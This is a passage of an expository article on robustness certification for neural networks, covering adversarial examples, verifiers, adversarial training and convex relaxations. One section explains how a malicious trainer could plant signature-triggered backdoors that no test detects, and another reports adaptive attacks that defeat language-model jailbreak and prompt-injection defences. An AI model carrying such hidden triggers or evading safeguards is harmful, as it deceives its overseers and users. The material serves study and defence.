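# Worst-case guarantees for neural networks: whether formal robustness certification can ever be complete

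## What a worst-case guarantee is, and three meanings of "complete"

A worst-case guarantee for a neural network is a proof that no input in a stated set makes the network misbehave. Ordinary testing gives a weaker result. An engineer who runs the network on a sample of inputs learns roughly how often it errs on inputs of that kind, but not what it does on an input nobody tried. That is enough for many uses, but not where a single rare failure does serious harm or where an opponent chooses the input. Over the past decade, researchers in neural network verification, also called robustness certification, have developed methods for analyzing whole sets of inputs at once. Whether the resulting guarantees can ever be complete depends a good deal on the meaning of "complete", which has one technical sense and two looser ones.

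### Networks, margins and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. In an image classifier the input is a list of pixel values, the output is one score for each class, and the answer is the class with the highest score. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write the standard case as a chain of layers:

$$z_1 = x, \qquad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_{i+1}), \qquad f(x) = \hat z_l$$

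Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector $b_i$, and applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$ to every entry. The last layer omits the ReLU, and its entries are the scores. Because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the small example $\max(0, 2x+1)$, which is zero up to $x = -1/2$ and rises in a straight line after that. An image classifier of this kind is also piecewise linear but has far more pieces.

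The quantity to watch is the margin, the lead of one class over its closest rival. If $y$ is the answer at the original input, the margin at some other input $x'$ is

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x')$$

As long as it is positive, the answer is still $y$. Once it drops below zero, another class has overtaken.

Very small changes to an input can push the margin below zero. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would move each one to a different class. They named the results adversarial examples. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs printed in the paper as ostriches, though a person can hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel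 values running from 0 to 1. The paper's tests on handwritten digits bear more directly on guarantees, because they show that good performance under heavy random noise tells us very little about the worst small change. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to zero.

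Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trace the difference between worst-case and random perturbations to simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, it rises by 7. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the sum by about 0.07, a hundred times less. This gap grows with the number of inputs, which is large for images. The value 0.007 comes from the paper's demonstration on the classifier GoogLeNet, where it matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

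### Local robustness

A guarantee needs a statement of which changes it covers. The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs over which someone claims the guarantee, and the usual choice is everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The choice of $p$ fixes how one measures distance. With $p = \infty$ no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$; with $p = 2$ the limit applies to ordinary straight-line distance, and with $p = 1$ to the sum of all the changes. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at $x$ if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ in $B_\epsilon(x)$. In terms of the margin, the condition is that

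$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(x') > 0$$

This form is useful because it reduces a claim about infinitely many inputs to a claim about one number. Showing that the smallest margin is above zero proves the claim for every input in the set, without testing each one.

Local robustness is the best-studied case of a more general kind of property, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes as $x \in \mathcal{D}_{in} \Rightarrow f(x) \in \mathcal{D}_{out}$. This means that whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The formal statement of such a property is called the specification. Albarghouthi gives an example from aviation, in which a network steers an autonomous aircraft clear of intruding aircraft. The specification requires the network's score for doing nothing to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the intruder is slow and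 more than 55,947 feet away and the autonomous aircraft is fast. Unlike local robustness, this specification involves no original input and no $\epsilon$.

### The truth between an attack and a certificate

Attacks and certificates bound the smallest margin from opposite sides. An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the answer. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust there, since anyone can run the network on the input it found. A failed attack proves nothing, because the search may have missed such an input. A certificate is a proof of local robustness at one input, and researchers often state it as a radius within which the answer cannot change. If the nearest input with a different answer lies at distance $r$, an attack that succeeds at distance $d$ shows that $r \le d$, and a certificate of radius $c$ shows that $c \le r$. Similarly, the true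 share of robust inputs in a test set lies between the share that is certified and the share that withstands attack.

On small networks, one can measure the gap between the two sides. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact answer for every test image on several classifiers of handwritten digits. The table gives their results for one architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, trained separately for each radius. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it, either as given or after some change within the radius. The attack is projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for a worse input, and the certificates are the best from earlier work on the same networks.

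| Radius ε | Error on unchanged images | Error the attack found | True error | Upper bound from earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At a radius of 0.3, the attack alone would have suggested that 77.3% of images were safe, while the earlier certificates guaranteed only 65.0%. The true share was 74.2%. Both gaps widen as the radius grows, and at 0.4 the attack missed vulnerabilities in nearly 10% of the images. These conditions also favoured the certificates, because the networks had been trained to be easy to certify. Tjeng and colleagues observe that such bounds are weak on networks trained without that aim. For networks as large as those companies deploy, nobody can usually compute the true error, so only the two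 bounds are available.

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A network that answers "seven" to every image is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certificate at a stated radius. Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always allows an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny.

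### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". With "violated" it should supply a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes completeness as producing a proof or a counterexample for any neural network in a finite amount of time.

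A toy network shows how a verifier can return "unknown" even when a property holds. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, let the two neurons be $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the margin be $1.5 - a - b$. Since $a + b$ is the absolute value of $x$, the margin never falls below 0.5 and the property holds. A fast verifier that works with intervals bounds each neuron separately. It finds that $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, so it can only place the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. It returns "unknown" because its separate bounds don't capture the fact that $a$ and $b$ are never large together.

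Both neurons are unstable because the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative within the set. Splitting the range at $x = 0$ removes the difficulty, because $a$ is zero on the left half, $b$ is zero on the right half, and the computed lower bound is 0.5 on each. The interval method is sound but incomplete on its own, and Boetius and colleagues note that it becomes complete when combined with repeated splitting.

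Soundness matters more than completeness in practice, and the rules of the field's annual contest reflect that. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, because a counterexample is easy to check. A mistaken "holds" is much harder to catch. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that a verifier with a sound design may still contain programming errors, and that there is no ready way to tell whether its claim is true if no one can find a counterexample.

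### Three questions behind one word

In its technical sense, "complete" describes a verifier that always reaches a decision, given enough time. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks, but the worst-case running time grows so fast that it rules out most networks of practical size. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one. For example, on a network with only 500 ReLUs, at radius 0.1 and with 20 minutes allowed per image, their program could establish only that the true error was between 14.36% and 30.81%.

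A complete guarantee can also mean one that covers every input. Even a better verifier cannot provide this, because some inputs are not robust. If a classifier gives two images different answers, its answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Every perturbation set around that point, however small, contains inputs with both answers. So a classifier that gives more than one answer cannot be locally robust everywhere. This may not matter in practice, since most points in the space of images are meaningless noise, and what counts is whether the images people care about are far enough from the boundary. In the first row of the table, a verifier that decided every case found that 4.38% of these images were not. A certificate also applies to only one input, so certified accuracy on a test set is an average, and each new input needs its own certification.

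The worry may also be about what the proof covers. A verifier usually analyses a mathematical model of the network, while the deployed network runs on particular hardware with rounded numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference and reports misleading every sound verifier its authors knew of. The property being proved may also be narrower than the one we want. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why we train networks to do it. We can specify only part of the task, such as stability under slight changes of brightness, and a proof of that does not cover rotated images. Albarghouthi counts himself among those who think specification is harder than verification.

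### From classifiers to powerful systems

The wider question of whether guarantees of this kind could make powerful AI systems safe comes partly from AI alignment, the study of how to get such systems to act as their designers intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for a system whose failures could quickly do irreversible damage. Such a system, he argued, must not have even a small chance of failing too badly, including in unfamiliar situations. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the likelier reasons alignment might prove impossible with methods like today's.

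Christiano named three approaches. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that would cause a catastrophe, and the developers train the model on those inputs. But the adversary will miss some failures that later occur in the real world. Verification would prove that no input causes a catastrophe, but the proofs are very hard for any interesting model, and it is unclear what to try to prove. Transparency means looking inside the model to see under what conditions it would fail. He expected each approach to be partial and hoped that they would work in combination.

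Christiano also narrowed the target to malign failures, in which a system continues to act competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, perhaps to the advantage of an outside attacker. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He was more hopeful about malign ones, partly because training shapes only what the model actually uses during training, so the competence behind a malign failure should leave traces there. He granted that the distinction is not always clear. For example, a system that guesses human preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the best plan turns a small error into something that works against people.

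By this division, a classifier's mistaking a bus for an ostrich is a benign failure. Nearly all measurements of certified robustness concern cases like this, where a formula can specify the set of perturbations. A guarantee against malign failure would have to cover everything a system may encounter in use. The methods may carry over, but success with benign failures is weak evidence about malign ones.

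Adversarial training works on networks far too large to verify and makes them measurably harder to fool. Only formal certification yields proofs that hold even against attacks nobody has invented yet, but either the bounds are loose or the networks must be small. Some researchers hope that explaining the algorithm inside a network would allow proofs that are both tight and short. Others would estimate how rare failures are instead of trying to rule them out.

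## Adversarial training, and why surviving attacks is not a guarantee

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Adversarial training first uses an attack to alter each training input so that the loss rises, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. This method has produced the image classifiers that are hardest to fool in practice, but it never proves that a network is robust, for several reasons.

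### The objective and the training loop

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $(x, y)$ for an input and its correct class, $S$ for the allowed changes and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum describes an attacker who looks for the allowed change that most increases the loss on each input. The outer minimum describes a developer who chooses weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

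Solving the inner problem exactly would amount to a guarantee. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If this loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, $p$ exceeds one half and the network chooses the correct class. A proof that the inner maximum at $x$ is below $\log 2$ would therefore certify the network at $x$. In this sense, Mądry and colleagues described a small adversarial loss as a guarantee against every allowed attack.

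Nobody can usually compute that maximum for a large network, because the loss has a great many separate peaks within the perturbation set. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a change to each pixel raises the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ brings the result back into the perturbation set. One round of adversarial training then runs as follows:

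1. Draw a batch of training images and apply a random allowed change to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the images that result, and go on to the next batch.

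Mądry and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their attack on handwritten digits took 40 steps of 0.01 and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a round of training with the ten-step version now in common use takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

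Step 5 rests on Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory. It implies that if the attack has found the true worst change, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at that point also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem applies only to continuously differentiable functions, which ReLU networks are not, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

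They also had evidence that PGD is a good attack. For each of several test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and recorded each run's final loss. The runs reached many different peaks, roughly as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but the peaks were nearly the same height, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse inputs, so a network trained against PGD would resist all such attacks. Their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, whereas a one-step attack cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design to 6.4%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 87.3% of unchanged photographs and 45.8% of attacked ones.

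### The case for adversarial training

PGD requires only gradients, which ordinary training already uses, so adversarial training suits almost any architecture. Developers need not replace any layer with one that is easier to analyse. Singh, Croce and Hein devised a version for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied it to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, two quite different designs for image recognition.

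Adversarial training also benefits from scale. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks put every image in the same class, though ordinary training of the same networks worked. Larger networks fitted the attacked images increasingly well. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) scaled this up to a model of about a billion parameters and a training set of about a billion images. The model reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, beating the previous record by 11.4 points.

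Researchers compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on each model and records any lower accuracy later found by a stronger attack. The table shows the leaders on three datasets. The CIFAR figures are each model's lowest known accuracy under attack. The ImageNet figures are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and cover only AutoAttack.

| Dataset and radius | Leading model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
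|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million synthetic images. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same list, so seven years of work added almost 30 points. The one entry that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust, a five-layer network from 2020, classifies 44.73% of unchanged images correctly and has a proven accuracy of 32.24% under attack. AutoAttack reduces that network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true accuracy under attack lies between those last two figures. The leader has no such proof, and its true accuracy under attack could be anywhere from zero to 73.71%. Defenders of adversarial training would reply that the true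 figure is probably close to the measured one, and that 70% in practice is worth more than a proven 32%.

The leaderboard has hardly changed in the past two years. In July 2026 Bunzel found that its newest model dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 leader. The lack of new entries may partly reflect a loss of interest in these datasets. The billion-parameter ImageNet model, for instance, does not appear in the ImageNet ranking, though it is stronger than every model there. Bunzel also shows that the robust models are less accurate on unattacked images than normally trained networks of the same architecture, by about 8.5 points on average on ImageNet.

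There is some evidence that scale alone will not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. More of either shrinks its own term, but $E$ remains. The fitted curve levels off at an accuracy of about 90% under attack. Getting that far would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best model took a little over $10^{21}$, so this is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude and a rough guide at most.

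People scored no higher than 90% in a small study by the same team, because some attacks changed the photographs so much that they no longer matched their labels. If that estimate is right, the best network is about 16 points below human performance rather than 26, and some of the failures the benchmark counts are caused by flaws in the perturbation set.

### A lower bound on the worst case

PGD always returns some allowed change $\hat\delta$, and the loss there can't exceed the maximum:

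$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues put it. A low value for this bound is not by itself evidence that the worst-case loss is low, since that loss can still be arbitrarily large.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against a weaker attack that takes a single large step. With large perturbations, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces, but they had no robustness against PGD. Training had reduced the loss on the images the attack could find, but other images nearby still caused much higher loss.

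A small constructed network shows how PGD can fail in the same way. Suppose an attacker may change each of $d$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, so that the perturbation set is a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to input $i$, choose a number $\eta$ much smaller than $\epsilon$, and let the margin be

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta - \delta_i)\right)$$

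If any $\delta_i$ is zero or negative, the sum is at least $\eta$, the outer ReLU gives zero, and the margin is 1. If every $\delta_i$ is at least $\eta$, the sum is zero and the margin is −1, so the answer is wrong. The network therefore errs only inside the smaller cube where every input has increased, which has sides half as long as those of the box. Outside this cube the margin is constant, so the gradient is zero and PGD that starts there never moves.

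The attack can succeed only if its random start lands in the cube. Each coordinate has an even chance of being positive, so the probability is $2^{-d}$. In two dimensions that is one in four. In 20 dimensions it is one in 1,048,576, and even 100,000 restarts, as many as Mądry and colleagues used on an image, would all miss the cube about 91% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the probability falls to about $10^{-925}$, too small for any realistic number of restarts to help.

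Yet anyone who reads the formula can see the failure, since raising every input by $\epsilon$ produces it. An interval-based verifier would place the margin between −1 and 1 and return "unknown", which nobody could mistake for evidence of safety.

Nobody has shown that training produces networks like this one, and the restart experiments are some evidence that it usually doesn't. But Mądry and colleagues themselves acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, and exact measurements by Tjeng and colleagues showed that attacks do miss in milder ways.

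The measured accuracy of a fixed network also tends to fall as the search improves. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. Their CIFAR-10 classifier scored 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20.

### Robustness that does not carry over to new inputs

Even training against a perfect attack would secure only the neighbourhoods of the training images. In ordinary machine learning, good performance on enough training examples usually carries over to new ones, but robustness carries over less well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical CIFAR-10 run that trains a network against 10-step PGD and tests it against 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the training step size first drops, at epoch 100, then falls significantly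 as training continues, a decline called robust overfitting.

Part of the explanation is that robustness can require far more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple case. They took two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, scattered around opposite centres, with so much noise in each coordinate that no single coordinate reveals the class. A learner that combines all the coordinates needs only one labelled example to classify new points with 99% accuracy. Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Unless the number of examples is at least of the order

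$$\frac{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

no learning method of any kind does noticeably better than guessing on attacked points. The shortage is one of information, so neither a better attack nor a better network would make up for it. Real photographs are not noisy points around two centres, but the theorem fits what has happened on CIFAR-10, where the original training set has 50,000 images and the teams at the top of the leaderboard have added between 50 million and 300 million synthetic ones.

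Adversarial training can face a deeper obstacle that more data would not remove. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied learning from a fixed class of possible classifiers. The VC dimension of a class measures how flexible it is. When it is finite, a learner can succeed in the ordinary sense by picking a member of the class that fits enough examples. The robust counterpart is to pick a member that withstands every allowed change to the training examples. Adversarial training attempts this, where the class is the set of classifiers that one architecture can produce with different weights. The paper constructs a class of very low VC dimension, and a set of allowed changes to each point, for which every method of this kind fails however many examples it receives, even though the class contains a perfectly robust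 classifier.

They also proved that robust learning is possible for any class of finite VC dimension if the learner may output something outside the class, such as a majority vote among several members. The number of examples their method needs can be exponential in the VC dimension, which would be far too many for a large network. Their negative result depends on artificial perturbation sets, so it does not show that real image classifiers face this obstacle. It does rule out a general theorem that perfect adversarial training on enough data must produce a robust network.

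All of this concerns new inputs that resemble the training data, and inputs that don't are a further difficulty. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was between 10 and 20, depending on the measure. So there is a huge variety of images that the network confidently classifies as cats but no person would.

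They proposed that this also explains why adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images. In a simplified model, they represented the accepted set as an ellipsoid placed at random in a 3,072-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512. Among 18 real networks, those with lower-dimensional accepted sets tended to have higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Even the most robust of these networks accepted vast sets of unrecognizable images. Adversarial training had shrunk those sets, but in all but a few classes they remained far larger than the sets people would accept.

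### Failures that testing cannot reach

Attacks may happen to miss a failure, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that there can also be failures that no efficient test would find. Their proof uses digital signatures, short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. A dishonest trainer takes a good classifier and adds a component that reads part of the input as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. On every other input, the altered classifier behaves exactly like the original.

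A tester without the key can submit as many inputs as time allows, but would notice a difference only by forging a valid signature, which the security of the scheme makes infeasible. The key holder can add a valid signature to any input by changing it slightly. Even if the original classifier were perfectly robust, the altered one would have an adversarial example next to every input and still pass every test that the original passes.

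The result assumes a malicious trainer and does not show how often such failures arise by accident. It also covers only testers who submit inputs and observe the answers; someone who could read the weights might recognise the added component. For one simple type of network, however, Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction that, under an assumption from lattice cryptography, stays hidden even from someone who can read the weights.

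Unlike testing, a sound verifier would never certify the altered classifier, because the property is false. But if the signature scheme is secure, verification can't reliably find counterexamples for such classifiers quickly any more than testing can, because doing so would mean forging signatures. Even the best verifier must therefore often take impractically long or return "unknown".

Christiano's argument applies even if nobody attacks the system. He supposes that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds of search. An adversary that searched for a year would then find 23 failures. A thousand times as much search would bring the total only to 33, since each doubling of effort yields one more. If the system then met a million times as many situations in use as the adversary tried in that year, about 20 failures that the year of testing missed would appear. The exact rate is only an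 illustration. The argument depends on failures becoming steadily harder to find and on the system meeting more situations in use than its developers can test. The second condition is very likely to hold for any widely used system.

He suggests making the adversary's task easier. For example, the adversary could use tools for understanding the network to guess where it fails, or could alter the network's internal activations directly instead of having to find an input that produces them. These measures would help the adversary, perhaps a great deal. But even if it found every failure, the developers would have no way of knowing that it had.

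### The record of broken defences

Researchers have often announced defences that withstood attack, only for others to break them later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker, which hid the adversarial examples without removing them. Suitable attacks overcame six of the seven completely and the other one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the newer defences they re-examined, even though the inventors of those defences knew this history and had tried to design attacks specifically against their own work.

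RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 whose accuracy under attack is between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than an undefended network. Scores at the top can also be too high. A version of the current leader modified with a technique named MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified leader. Another CIFAR-10 network that uses MeanSparse lost 3.1 points, and a CIFAR-100 network lost 2.5, so the ImageNet leader, which also uses it, may be less robust than its 62.12% suggests. Around 2020, RobustBench's maintainers gave as a reason for the project that, after more than 2,000 papers, it was still unclear which defences worked and which only seemed to.

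Adversarial training has fared much better than its rivals in these re-examinations. Athalye and colleagues examined the defence of Mądry and colleagues along with eight others, and found no fault with its claims. Its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen by less than two points since 2017. So for small changes to images, the accuracy measured by carefully attacking an adversarially trained network is probably close to the true figure. But this confidence comes from experience with one type of problem and has not transferred well to others.

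Go-playing programs are a good test because they are far stronger than any human and the rules determine who has won. In 2022, researchers found that KataGo, one of the best, nearly always lost to an adversary that was a poor player but had been trained to exploit it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair this weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They tested a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions from the earlier attacks, and another that they had put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining themselves. Both held up well against the old adversaries, but newly trained ones beat the first version in about nine games out of ten and the second in about four out of five. A program with a different network architecture also lost to a new adversary. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, so training had worked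 against the attacks it included without removing the underlying flaw.

Defences for language models have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences, some of which involved training the model against attacks. They aim to stop users from extracting forbidden answers, or to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking control of the model. For most of them, the reported success rate of attacks had been close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised that rate above 90% for most of them.

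*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest test of Christiano's proposal. The team built a classifier to filter a language model's continuations of short stories, and the classifier had to reject every continuation in which someone came to harm. Here no formula defines the perturbation set, since any text counts, and people had to do most of the attacking. Contractors, some using a tool that suggested promising edits, looked for harmful continuations that the classifier would accept, and the team trained the classifier on what they found.

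After this training, contractors needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a new failure with the tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. Performance on ordinary text did not suffer. The classifier improved but was still far from never failing, and the researchers later said their first public account had been too positive for such weak results. If failures become harder to find at the rate Christiano supposed, removing one doubles the time needed to find the next.

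## Bounding a network's output with convex relaxations

A certificate needs a lower bound on the margin that holds throughout the perturbation set. Many verifiers compute this bound with a convex relaxation. They enclose all the network's possible outputs in a larger convex set, then minimize the margin over that set.

### The case for accepting "unknown"

Exact verification of a ReLU network can take exponentially long, because each unstable neuron can be on or off, so $k$ of them allow up to $2^k$ combinations. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can take several hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons (Roth, 2021, *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*).

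A proof often needs much less than the exact answer. Let $R$ be the set of all combinations of neuron values that the network can produce on the perturbation set, and let $S$ be a convex set that contains $R$. Then

$$\min_{S} m \;\le\; \min_{R} m$$

where $m$ is the margin. If the left side is positive, so is the right side, and the property holds. If the true smallest margin is 3, a computed bound of 0.5 proves robustness just as well as the exact figure would. If the left side is negative, the worst point in $S$ may be one that no input produces, and the verifier answers "unknown". Such a method is sound but incomplete.

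A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a linear function on a convex set is a global minimum, so a solver that can no longer improve its answer by a small step has found the worst point. Running PGD on the network itself gives no such guarantee. Convex constraints can represent a network's linear layers exactly, but not a ReLU, because its graph bends. The methods below differ mainly in how they enclose that graph in a convex set.

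A network with a single ReLU is enough to compare them. It computes the larger of two numbers:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + c, \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \qquad a = x_1 - x_2$$

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below some threshold. A method that bounds the output by 1.5 can prove this for a threshold of 1.6 but not for 1.4, although the output stays below both.

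### Intervals

Interval bound propagation records only a smallest and a largest value for each neuron. If the values $v$ entering a linear layer lie between $l$ and $u$, the values leaving it lie within

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with all its signs made positive. A ReLU then simply applies to both ends of the range. This takes two matrix products per layer, about twice the work of running the network once, so the method is practical for any network that one can run at all.

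In the example, $a$ lies between −1 and 1 and $c$ lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges of $x_2$ and $c$ gives an output range of 0 to 2. The output could reach 2 only if $x_2$ and $c were both 1, but $c$ is 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Interval bounds don't capture any such relation between neurons. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

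### The triangle

The triangle relaxation keeps the relation between a ReLU's input and its output. If $a$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \ge a, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

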